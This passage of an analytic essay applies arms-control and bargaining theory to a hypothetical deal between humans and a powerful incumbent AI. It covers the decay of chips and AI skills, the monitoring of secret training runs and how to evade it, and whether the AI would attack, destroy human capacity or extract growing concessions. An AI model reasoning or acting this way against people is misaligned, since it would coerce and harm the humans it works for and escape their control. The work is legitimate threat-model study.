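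Much of their evidence concerns countries that had good information and still struggled. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the argument, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority. They took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos.

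American laboratories had similar trouble learning from each other. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, when the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests still failed. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. Dennis also writes that the national laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people this skilled.

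Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and would have needed years to produce the plutonium however well its designers understood the bomb. The Livermore designers wanted to make weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos, using new materials and techniques, so their failures may show only that new designs often fail. And if reinventing the bomb from documents takes four years, uninvention would amount to a delay of only a few years. Dennis similarly thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but would make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

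### Fogbank

The United States unintentionally tested part of the uninvention argument with a classified material code-named Fogbank, which is used in some of its warheads, including the submarine-carried W76. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making Fogbank in 1989. About ten years later, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more, but found that nobody knew how to make it.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the agency in charge of the warheads had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Relearning the process added $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment and delayed the first warheads by at least a year. The agency had also spent $23 million developing a substitute in case the relearning failed.

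Los Alamos published a technical explanation the same year. The engineers had rebuilt the old process as faithfully as they could, but the product was still not right. They eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, and that modern suppliers' better cleaning removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they thought they were doing would have left it out.

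Fogbank shows that a well-funded institution can lose tacit knowledge within about 20 years, even when it still needs that knowledge. People recovered it with a delay of about a year, but only one material was involved, and the laboratories still employed thousands of weapons scientists. Humans who had given up AI research completely might face several such problems at once, with nobody nearby who had worked on anything similar.

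### Replies to the uninvention argument

The best-known evidence against the argument is the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore ran from 1964 to 1967 to find out whether a country with no weapons experience could design a nuclear bomb. The laboratory hired young physicists who knew nothing about the subject and gave them no access to secret information. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. They chose the plutonium implosion design, the harder of the two basic types, because the easier one seemed too simple to impress anybody. The design took them about three person-years. Experienced designers judged that the bomb would have worked, with an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

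But the three physicists only designed a bomb. They never had to purify plutonium, machine it or cast the explosives around it, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in those steps. When they needed to know how an explosive would behave, they described an experiment in writing, and Livermore staff told them what the result would have been. A real beginner would have had to run the experiment, probably getting it wrong a few times. The project is good evidence that secrecy does not protect basic designs for long, but weaker evidence about how quickly a country could build a bomb.

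A second reply draws on the history of the American weapons laboratories after the country's last nuclear test, in September 1992. *Repairing credibility* (2012), by Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke, examines this period. The laboratories could no longer prove a designer's judgement right by setting off a bomb, and shifted towards computer simulation, smaller experiments and close study of ageing warheads. This suggests that an institution that stays open after its original practice stops can replace some of the expertise it loses with other knowledge. Whether this would help after a promise not to build a rival AI is much less clear, because the laboratories kept their budgets, their computers and most of their mission. A group of former AI researchers would keep none of these unless the deal allowed it.

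### What would survive of AI know-how

People can copy a finished AI model, unlike a bomb. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone with an exact copy of them has the model. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model, along with a report on how it had trained it. V3 has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, so it fits on one ordinary hard drive. Somebody could store a few copies for 20 years, and the model would work as well as it did on release, provided there were still chips to run it on.

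Saved weights would spare humans a lot of work, because they could improve an old model instead of training a new one from scratch. But the weights don't include the knowledge needed to build a much better model. DeepSeek withheld its training data and some of its training software, and most other companies that release weights are no more open.

Methods survive as well, and old models have become very cheap to reproduce. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated in early 2026 that training GPT-2 cost the company about $43,000 in 2019 and took a week on 32 of Google's AI chips. With nanochat, a small open program that he maintains, he trained a model of similar quality in about three hours on eight H100s for about $73, almost a 600-fold reduction in cost in seven years. Some of the reduction comes from better chips, but a lot comes from better methods, which anyone can download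 as code. A person with eight working GPUs could repeat the run in 2046 without understanding most of it.

GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, and this kind of recipe may stop working as projects get larger. In 2022, Meta published the logbook from training its OPT-175B model. Hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, on just 992 GPUs. Training also became unstable several times, and the engineers had to decide, partly by trial and error, which earlier checkpoint to restart from and which settings to change.

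Some of that skill has since been built into software. The Llama 3 job used about 16 times as many GPUs but needed only three major interventions by staff. (The two counts may use different definitions, but the difference is very large.) Dennis describes the same change in PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine that does it. Know-how built into equipment or software is no longer lost when the people who first had it are gone, but somebody still has to repair the software when it fails in a situation its developers didn't plan for.

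Training runs produce such situations regularly. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how engineers at the AI company Hugging Face trained a small model on 384 GPUs. After a trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the model was doing worse than their older, smaller model had at the same point. Nothing had crashed and the model was still improving, but the engineers could tell something was wrong because they had done this before and had an earlier result to compare. They eventually traced the problem to an error in how they had set the random numbers on different GPUs, and restarted the training. That bug is now publicly documented, but the next project will probably have a different one.

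AI skills should last longer than weapons skills in one respect: people can keep practising by training a toy model for $73, while a bomb designer can't practise without a nuclear test, which the whole world would notice. This practice helps only up to a point, because many of the worst problems appear only with thousands of GPUs. Benkard found that only about 70% of experience carried over between two versions of the same plane, built in the same factory. The overlap between training a toy model and training a rival AI is surely smaller.

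The number of experienced people might then fall about as fast as the number of working chips. Suppose 2,000 people today could each run some part of a frontier training project, a rival would need 300 of them, and 5% a year retire, die or become too out of practice to be useful. The pool would shrink to 300 after 37 years, or after 18 years if it lost 10% a year. These numbers are invented, but they are reasonable enough to suggest that human skill would not be the first thing to run out. In the earlier example of a million GPUs, it took 24 to 62 years before too few were left, and the chip factories could be in trouble much sooner.

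Rebuilding the skills would probably take at least about 19 months, which is how long Elon Musk's company xAI took to get from its announcement in July 2023 to the release of Grok 3, a model close to the best of its time. xAI had hired experienced researchers, could buy as many new chips as it could afford, and was joining a field where people still shared ideas. A rival project after a long pause would have none of these advantages. Beginners with good documents might need something like the four years that the Soviet Union took to build an atomic bomb, if they had the chips. This is a guess from one case in another field, and it covers only regaining the old skills, which might not be enough if the incumbent AI had kept improving.

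### Losing AI assistance

All these estimates are based on people doing AI research, which is less and less the case. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and other companies may count differently or depend on AI less.

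People trying to build a rival might lose their AI coding tools all at once, because the incumbent AI was itself the tool, because it controlled the data centres, or because nobody could trust a similar model to help build its competitor. If they had been writing 20% of the code and then had to write all of it at the same speed, they would spend five times as many hours coding.

The real loss could be smaller. Companies write some of this code only because AI has made it easy, and a project short of labour would do without it. Writing code is also only one part of AI research, which includes choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish. But the loss could be larger if AI systems had written software that no remaining employee fully understood. An engineer would then have to learn how it worked before fixing it, perhaps while an expensive training run stood idle.

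This loss has a limit, because people have shown that they can build a model as good as GPT-4 almost entirely by themselves. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when AI coding assistants could do little more than complete a few lines at a time. People have not shown that they can build the models of 2026 without more AI help than that, and a rival strong enough to threaten the incumbent AI would probably have to be much better than GPT-4. Humans who assumed they could build next year's model because they had just built this year's with AI help would overestimate their leverage from the start.

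The loss also differs from forgetting because it could be reversible. If people got their tools back, they would recover most of the lost speed immediately. Their ability to work without the tools depends on whether using them has gradually weakened their own skills.

### Does using AI weaken skill?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it can, though they cover short periods and none of them looked at AI researchers.

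The most relevant study is a randomised trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, published through Anthropic in January 2026 as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, taken without AI, the engineers who had used it scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill Hugging Face's engineers needed when their model was going wrong without obvious signs. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

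*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger trial, with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems in mathematics than those who had only their books and notes. In a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than the group that had never had it. Another version of the chatbot, which gave hints written by teachers instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly harm exam scores. So the damage depends on how people use the tool, and they can avoid most of it.

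Both trials tested whether people learn less. There is less evidence that experts lose a skill they already have. The study that attracted the most attention, by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), covered 19 experienced doctors in Poland who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. Their clinics had introduced an AI system that points out the growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the two periods may have differed in other ways, such as the doctors' workload or which patients they examined without AI. If the AI was the cause, the doctors became measurably less skilled in only about three months.

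In AI research, new staff failing to learn the skills may matter more than experienced staff losing them. Engineers who trained large models in 2022 have done the work by hand and might regain their skills with some practice. Somebody who joined a laboratory in 2026 may never have debugged a large project without AI. If 5% of experienced staff leave each year and their replacements never learn to work without AI, 40% of the workforce would lack that ability after ten years, even if there were no deal or pause in AI research. This assumes the worst about new staff, and companies could prevent some of the damage by making people practise, as airlines do with pilots who mostly use autopilot. But they have little commercial reason to do so while the tools keep working.

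Humans could also keep some of the tools. An open-weight coding model on a private computer would still work if the incumbent AI shut down every commercial service, so the rival project wouldn't have to go back to the methods of 2022. But the model would need some of the ageing chips that the project was short of. It might also share the incumbent AI's goals, or the incumbent might have tampered with it. With few people left who could write the code themselves, the project would have trouble checking the model's work.

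## Does losing the capacity make the human promise more believable?

Losing the capacity would make the promise more believable eventually, but probably not when it mattered most. An AI deciding whether to accept the deal would face humans who still had their chips, factories and engineers. At the lower of the two failure rates for GPUs, 69% of the chips would still work ten years later. The argument that the loss would help comes from bargaining theory written about people and states.

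### Giving up an option on purpose

The economist Thomas Schelling studied negotiators who gain by giving up some of their own freedom. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller won't believe that $16,000 is his limit. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet makes $16,000 his real limit, and he can prove it to the seller.

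That buyer limits his own options to get a better price, whereas humans would be limiting theirs to reassure the AI. Schelling discusses reassurance separately, and one of his cases closely resembles this one. A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him. In another case, two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy its usefulness.

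Letting AI factories rot would be like destroying the island, and it would be harder to undo than a contract. Schelling points out that the house seller could find the other party to the bet and pay him a modest sum to cancel it. Nobody could undo the loss of a factory that way. Schelling also says that giving up an option is a needless sacrifice unless the other side can see and understand it.

The kidnapping also shows the problem with relying on gradual decay. A prisoner who could immediately forget his captor's face would be safe to release, but if he will take twenty years to forget it, releasing him tonight is no safer.

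### Bargaining over power

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, gives a mathematical version of the argument that losing the capacity makes the promise more believable. Two sides bargain over a territory of size 1 in two periods. In each period, the side that may grow stronger makes an offer, and the other side either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory in every remaining period. The rising side would win with probability p(1) in the first period and p(2) in the second, and the other side suffers a one-time loss of c if there is a war. Both sides value the second period at δ times the first, where δ is less than 1. Neither side has private information, so neither can bluff.

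Humans are the rising side here because they might build a rival AI, and the incumbent AI is the declining side. Even a very powerful AI can count as declining, because the argument requires only that the human chance of winning might increase.

In the second period the AI could get 1 − p(2) − c by fighting, so humans would offer it exactly that. In the first period, the most they could offer is the whole territory. The best the AI could hope for from peace is therefore

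1 + δ[1 − p(2) − c]

If it fights in the first period instead, it expects

(1 + δ)[1 − p(1)] − c

Fighting is better for the AI when the second expression is larger, which simplifies to

p(2) > a·p(1) + b·c, where a = (1 + δ)/δ and b = (1 − δ)/δ

This is Chadefaux's first proposition. Humans might want to promise the AI a larger share in the second period, but by then they would be stronger and have no reason to keep the promise.

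Suppose δ is 0.9 and c is 0.1. If humans have a 0.01 chance of winning now, the AI should attack if it expects their chance to rise above 0.032. If they have a 0.10 chance now, the threshold is 0.222. So when humans are very weak, even a small improvement in their chances can provoke an attack.

These thresholds depend a lot on who makes the offers. In the model, humans make them, so the AI gets only what it could get by fighting. A very powerful AI might be able to make the offers itself. Chadefaux doesn't work through that case, but the algebra is similar. If humans would also lose 0.1 in a war, the threshold rises from 0.032 to 0.232. The AI tolerates much more risk because it now keeps the gains from avoiding a war.

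In Chadefaux's second proposition, the two sides can bargain over capabilities as well as territory, and each side's share of the capabilities determines its chance of winning in the next period. War then never happens in equilibrium, however large or fast the power shift might otherwise have been. Chadefaux proves this with a single offer, in which the rising side keeps the division of capabilities unchanged and takes a share of territory equal to its current chance of winning. Waiting then doesn't weaken the other side, and both avoid the losses of a war.

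Humans who gave up their rival-building capacity would be making an offer of this kind. They would only have to avoid becoming much stronger, not become weaker than they are at the start. Similarly, under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers limited their fleets, which by Chadefaux's count involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. He suspects such restraint is more common than it looks, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may never start building.

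Another of his examples is less encouraging. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border. General Joffre had the order reversed, and the two countries were at war within days. In the proof, a concession changes the balance of power by the next period. An order doesn't do that if a general can reverse it, and chips that take decades to fail would change the balance too slowly.

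### When bargaining over power fails

Chadefaux also lists reasons why sides may be unable to bargain over power, and most of them apply to this deal.

Some capabilities are hard to give up. A country can scrap a ship, but it can't hand over its experience or make its engineers forget what they know. Chadefaux thinks this is less serious than it appears, because knowledge is of little military use without equipment. He suggests that power might follow the formula

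p = M^a × I^(1−a)

where M stands for material capabilities, I for immaterial ones such as knowledge, and a is a constant unrelated to the one in the threshold. If a were 0.5, destroying 99% of the chips would cut human power to a tenth of its previous level, even if nobody forgot anything. The formula leaves out time, though. People who know how to make chips can make more of them, so destroying equipment achieves less when the knowledge survives.

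Capabilities may also be indivisible, as in Chadefaux's example of a state's first nuclear weapon. The rising side may then have to choose between a concession too small to prevent an attack and one so large that it leaves that side exposed. A rival AI may be similar, since a partly built one is not much of a threat.

A third difficulty arises when the same resources provide both comfort and power, as electricity and computers do. Chadefaux shows that war is then possible if the two sides value the future to different degrees. The danger comes when the rising side is too impatient to give up enough now and the declining side is patient enough to worry about the future. He warns that nobody can observe patience directly, but elected governments facing an AI that expects to exist for millions of years would seem to fit the description.

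The remaining exceptions concern politics among humans. A country that gives up capabilities to satisfy one opponent also becomes weaker against everyone else. Its leaders may also face a severe backlash at home. Prime Minister Hamaguchi of Japan signed a further naval treaty in 1930. Many in the army and on the right saw it as treason, and somebody later tried to assassinate him. Finally, a government can't bind its successors, who may value weapons for their own sake.

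### Degrees of irreversibility

Nuclear disarmament raises the same question: whether a state has lost an ability or only stopped using it. Ritchie treats irreversibility as a spectrum, building on a 2011 study that ranked forms of disarmament by how difficult and expensive it would be to rearm. At the weak end, a state takes its bombs apart but keeps the components, the factories and the staff. Towards the strong end, it abandons the weapons and every means of producing them. Ritchie extends the spectrum to civilian nuclear power, because a country with reactors could rearm sooner. The equivalent for AI would be closing the factories that make phone chips.

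A determined state could probably rearm eventually from any point on the spectrum if it ignored the time and cost, so Ritchie distinguishes adequate irreversibility from total irreversibility, which is unattainable. He also distinguishes weak decline, in which people stop using a technology but all its parts still exist, from strong decline, in which the parts are gone or nobody can fit them together any more.

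The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and has since been losing the ability to resume. A 1993 presidential directive required the government to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of deciding to. The weapons laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, ran exercises, and maintained a list of retired experts they could call on. In 2017 the Department of Energy estimated that a simple test would take 6 to 10 months to carry out if some rules could be waived, and that a test to develop a new capability would take 60 months. Ritchie cites a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which concluded that the country would struggle to meet the required times. The report quotes John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos official, who thought the country had essentially no readiness left and would have to reinvent the whole process.

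This history makes the human promise somewhat more believable, because it shows that a government can spend money on keeping an option open and still lose it. But American officials and experts, who have full access to the site, disagree about whether a test would take months or years, and an outside observer would know less. An AI that couldn't risk being wrong would have to plan for the shortest plausible time, so decay that it couldn't measure would do little to make the promise more believable.

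The table applies Ritchie's spectrum to AI. The rebuilding times are rough, untested guesses based on the evidence about chips, factories and skills.

| What humans have given up | What they still have | Time to build a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training large models | Chips, factories, staff | Months |
| All their AI chips | Factories for phone chips, staff | One to three years |
| Leading-edge factories, idle for several years | Suppliers, most staff | Two to four years |
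| Factories, suppliers and most experienced staff | Documents, older factories | Perhaps ten years or more |

### Why decay comes too late

If humans relied on decay alone, they would begin in the first row and might stay there for many years. This order is wrong for the AI because it would need the most reassurance at the start, while it was still weak.

Humans could lose the capacity sooner by destroying their chips instead of waiting for them to fail. This would move them from the first row to the second in weeks, and it is closer to what Chadefaux's second proposition requires. But the reassurance would then come from deliberate disarmament, and decay would only add to it later.

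Humans might not want to disarm all at once for an AI they had no reason to trust. For such cases, Schelling suggests dividing the bargain into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep their own money. If they take turns making small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution. Humans could similarly destroy a batch of chips each time the AI withdrew from some territory.

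But the batches would not be equally valuable. In the earlier example, there are a million GPUs and a rival needs 100,000. Destroying the first 900,000 would make a rival slower to build and probably weaker, but still possible. Destroying the next few thousand would make it impossible. This is Chadefaux's problem of lumpy capabilities again, and it means that much of the risk that small steps are meant to spread out would be concentrated near the end.

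### What the AI would have to see

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that having the bomb is a matter of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, he thought, might need a few weeks or less to build more. He noted that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. A responsible government would hide some because it would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same.

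Humans could hide a trained model even more easily, since its weights fit on a hard drive. The chips would be harder to hide, especially while running. At full power, 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. In storage they draw nothing and would fit in a large warehouse. The AI might not notice them until somebody switched them on, and by then a rival could be only months away.

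*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) discusses similar problems in a possible agreement between the United States and China to monitor large training runs. A country could split a run among several companies or jurisdictions so that no single site looked suspicious. It could also find more efficient methods and train a much better model without exceeding the agreed amount of computing. Daley also points out that if a forbidden run is discovered after the model has been trained and copied, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

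How hard this monitoring would be depends partly on what else the deal allows. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how civilian uses complicate agreements to limit a technology. Daley uses their comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same tank might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. He places AI in between, because a large data centre is easy to see but the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. The AI could treat any large data centre as a violation if humans had agreed to give them all up, but if humans kept some, it would have to find out what the chips were doing.

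Decay would reduce the amount of monitoring needed. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that may secretly arm while another state watches it. If secret arming costs nothing, their condition for a stable agreement without inspections reduces to

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the most the agreement can offer the arming state, and G is what that state would have once armed, both measured from what it would get if caught. Suppose a period is a month and G is five times S. If a month of secret work has a 10% chance of producing a rival, the AI needs at least a 44% chance of detecting the work. If decay has cut the chance of success to 1%, a 4% chance of detection is enough, provided S and G stay the same.

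### Why the AI might not pay for the promise

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare mainly because monitoring good enough to prove compliance can also make the monitored side easier to attack. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though, in their account, it had nothing to hide. It believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow its government. The inspections therefore never convinced the outside world, and this contributed to the war in 2003. The same trade-off explains why the most successful naval limits between the world wars covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone inspecting a shipyard.

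An incumbent AI would be a more dangerous inspector than most. To confirm that humans were losing the capacity to build rivals, it would have to know where the remaining chips, factories and engineers were, and it could then use that knowledge to destroy them. It would never concede more for the human promise than it would lose by removing the capacity itself. Every improvement in monitoring would reduce that loss, so making the promise easier to verify might also make it worth less.

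Part of the answer is that humans don't have to protect what no longer exists. They could crush a million GPUs in front of the AI's cameras without exposing anything they still needed. They would be in danger only when the AI asked for proof that nothing else remained. Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, but says that their effectiveness against a hostile state is still conjecture. They would presumably be even less reliable against an AI that could infer more than people can from small clues.

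Destroying the capacity by force would also be risky. Engineers live in cities, and a strike on them could start the general conflict that the deal was supposed to prevent. So an AI that could find everything would not always prefer to attack, but it would have a strong bargaining position.

### Many humans, many promises

The human promise would fail if any one capable group broke it. Suppose ten countries or companies could each build a rival, and each has a 1% chance per year of secretly trying. The chance that at least one tries within ten years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the capacity decayed until only two groups could try, the chance would fall to about 18%. Unlike a signed agreement, this decay would also limit people who never agreed to the deal.

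Decay would not affect everyone equally, though, and a country might rebuild out of fear of other countries. This is the third-party problem in Chadefaux's list. Schelling expected something similar in a world without nuclear weapons, where a dozen or so governments would keep plans to rearm quickly and have targets ready so they could destroy each other's facilities. In a crisis, he thought, the urge to strike first would dominate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that it is far from obvious that governments would find this temptation irresistible.

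Whichever is right about states, the AI would be in a different position because it would already be armed. It would have no race to win and could wait for better evidence. But it would have to act before anyone finished building a rival AI, and in the first years that might leave it only a few months.

### How much decay is enough?

None of these works gives a simple test of when the human promise would be safe to accept, but their arguments suggest one. It is a deliberate simplification:

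rebuilding time > time to detect a rebuild + time to stop it

The time to rebuild a rival and the time to detect the rebuild are both measured from when humans decide to break the promise. The time to stop the rebuild is measured from when the AI detects it. If rebuilding takes longer than detection and stopping combined, humans can't finish a rival before the AI intervenes, so the AI doesn't have to trust them. Decay helps by making rebuilding slower, and monitoring helps by making detection faster.

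Suppose humans could build a rival in 6 months when the deal begins, and this time grows by 2 months for every year they abstain. The AI has a 20% chance of noticing a secret project in any month, and then needs another 4 months to stop it. After a year and a half, rebuilding takes 9 months, which leaves the AI 5 months to notice. The chance that it fails to is 0.8^5, or 33%, even though it takes 5 months on average to notice a project. Relying on the average would therefore make the promise seem safe too early.

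| Years since the deal | Rebuilding time (months) | Months in which the AI must notice | Chance that it fails to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 17% |
| 6 | 18 | 14 | 4.4% |
| 9 | 24 | 20 | 1.2% |
| 12 | 30 | 26 | 0.3% |

The first three years of decay reduce the chance of failure by 47 percentage points, while the three years from year 9 to year 12 reduce it by less than one.

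How low the chance has to be depends on what the AI stands to lose. Chadefaux's threshold gives a rough idea, although combining the two models ignores that his has only two periods. Suppose a finished rival would give humans an even chance of winning a conflict, they have a 1% chance without one, and they are certain to try to build one. With δ and c as before, their overall chance of winning falls below the threshold of 0.032 after about six years. If the AI makes the offers and the threshold is 0.232, this takes less than a year. It also takes less than a year with the 0.032 threshold if there is only a one in ten chance that humans will try to build a rival. So human intentions, and the AI's beliefs about them, could matter as much as several years of decay.

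Better monitoring could replace much of the decay. If the AI had an 80% chance of noticing a project in any month, it would miss only 4% of projects started on the first day of the deal, about as few as it would miss after six years of decay in the original example. Destroying all the chips at the start might have a similar effect by increasing the rebuilding time to 18 months or more. Both would work at the start of the deal, when the AI most needs reassurance and natural decay has barely begun.

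The AI might still demand more. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and as Daley notes, neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests. An AI that regarded a rival as a threat to its whole future might likewise insist on lowering even a 0.3% risk. Humans would have good reason to refuse, because further decay would make their promise only slightly more credible while continuing to reduce their leverage.

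## What happens to the AI's promise as human capacity shrinks?

The AI's promise would become harder to rely on as human capacity shrank, because the AI would lose less by breaking it. Unless the AI happens to want people to survive anyway, it keeps the promise because of what it might lose in a conflict. That potential loss shrinks as humans lose the ability to build a rival. It also shrinks as the AI gets stronger, even if human capacity stays the same.

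### Two causes of falling leverage

If humans kept every chip in good condition, ran their factories and trained a new generation of engineers, their capacity would stop decaying. But they would face a more capable AI each year.

Goldstein counts this kind of power shift among the main reasons people and AI systems might fight. He measures power by the chance of winning a conflict, and gives three reasons to expect the AI's chance to rise. First, language models improve predictably as companies train them with more data and computing power, and have done so over many orders of magnitude. Second, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. Third, AI systems can help build better AI systems, so each improvement might make the next one come faster. This process seems to have started already, judging by how much of Anthropic's code Claude now writes.

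All this evidence comes from systems that companies were spending heavily to improve, and an incumbent AI might improve more slowly. A sudden jump in a test score also doesn't necessarily mean a sudden jump in the chance of winning a war, and Goldstein himself sees no obvious way to convert test scores into chances of winning.

A simple calculation can separate the effect of falling human power from the effect of growing AI power. It assumes that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined power. Humans start with one unit and the AI with nine, so the human chance starts at 0.10. In the first case, only human power changes, falling by 5% a year. In the second, only the AI's power changes, growing by 20% a year. In the third, both changes happen at once.

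| Years | Only humans decline | Only the AI improves | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.043 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Humans' chance of winning falls here mostly because the AI improves. Even if humans lost no capacity, their chance would still fall by more than four fifths in ten years. Both rates are invented, but the AI's 20% a year is modest compared with the growth of about 62% a year in chip performance implied by Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures.

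Preserving human capacity would also take resources from both humans and the AI. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes states that can deter each other only by spending heavily on weapons every year. If both are very patient, at least one of them prefers war once their combined military spending, as a share of everything they have, exceeds the share a war would destroy. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If a war would destroy 0.05 of the pot, and each year humans spent 0.02 on their reserve of chips and engineers while the AI spent 0.04 on guarding against it, their combined spending of 0.06 would exceed the loss from war, and at least one side would do better to fight.

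### How far the human share could fall

In the static model, humans should accept no less than p(1 − d), where p is their chance of winning a conflict and d is the share that the conflict would destroy. Suppose p starts at 0.10 and falls in proportion to human capacity, while d stays at 0.20. The table compares the case where humans retain 80% of their capacity each year with one where they retain 95%.

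| Years | Chance of winning, 80% retained | Least that humans accept | Chance of winning, 95% retained | Least that humans accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.077 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

The slower rate is close to the earlier estimates for well-cooled chips and experienced staff. The faster one gives almost the same chances as the "Both" column above, where humans lose only 5% a year and the rest of the change comes from the AI improving, so it is less pessimistic than it might seem.

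These are the smallest shares that humans would accept, and they might get more. The AI would concede at most p(1 − d) + d, which never falls below 0.20 if a conflict would destroy a fifth of everything. If the original deal gave humans 0.15, the AI would still rather honour it than fight, even if p fell to zero. But it could threaten to fight unless they took less, and humans with almost no chance of winning would find it hard to call the bluff.

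The damage humans could do might fall too. If d shrank at the same rate as p, then after about three years at the faster rate, or 13 at the slower one, the AI would prefer a war to leaving humans with 0.15.

The smooth decline in the table is also an assumption. In the earlier example of a million GPUs, the human chance of winning might hardly change until fewer than 100,000 were left, and then collapse within a year or two.

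### How small demands add up

An AI that had grown stronger could profit from its strength without a war, by repeatedly asking for slightly more than it had. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this kind of bargaining between two states. The paper belongs to the bargaining theory of war. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes this theory as having replaced, in widely used textbooks, an older one in which states simply seek victory.

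In Fearon's model, states divide a territory of size 1. Here the AI is the state that makes the demands, and the territory represents all the resources that produce power. Each year the AI announces a new division, and humans either accept it or fight. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. If the AI held a share x last year, it wins a war this year with probability q(x). This year's gains don't count yet, because the AI hasn't had time to turn them into power. Both sides value next year at δ times this year, and a war reduces humans' payoff by c.

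Humans who fight expect

[1 − q(x)]/(1 − δ) − c

Dividing by 1 − δ turns a yearly share into the value of receiving it every year for ever. If humans instead accept a demand that raises the AI's share to y, they keep 1 − y for this year. Next year the AI will again demand as much as it can get without a war, which will leave them exactly as well off as if they fought then. So the largest demand they will accept this year satisfies

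[1 − q(x)]/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − y) + δ × {[1 − q(y)]/(1 − δ) − c}

The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the value of one more year of peace followed by a weaker position.

Fearon proves that if q changes continuously with the AI's share, the two sides never fight. The AI can always find a demand small enough for humans to accept, and it gains nothing by asking for more, because both sides would lose something in a war. But a series of these small demands can still leave humans badly off.

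In the simplest case q(x) = x, so the AI's chance of winning equals its share. The equation then reduces to

y = x + c(1 − δ)²

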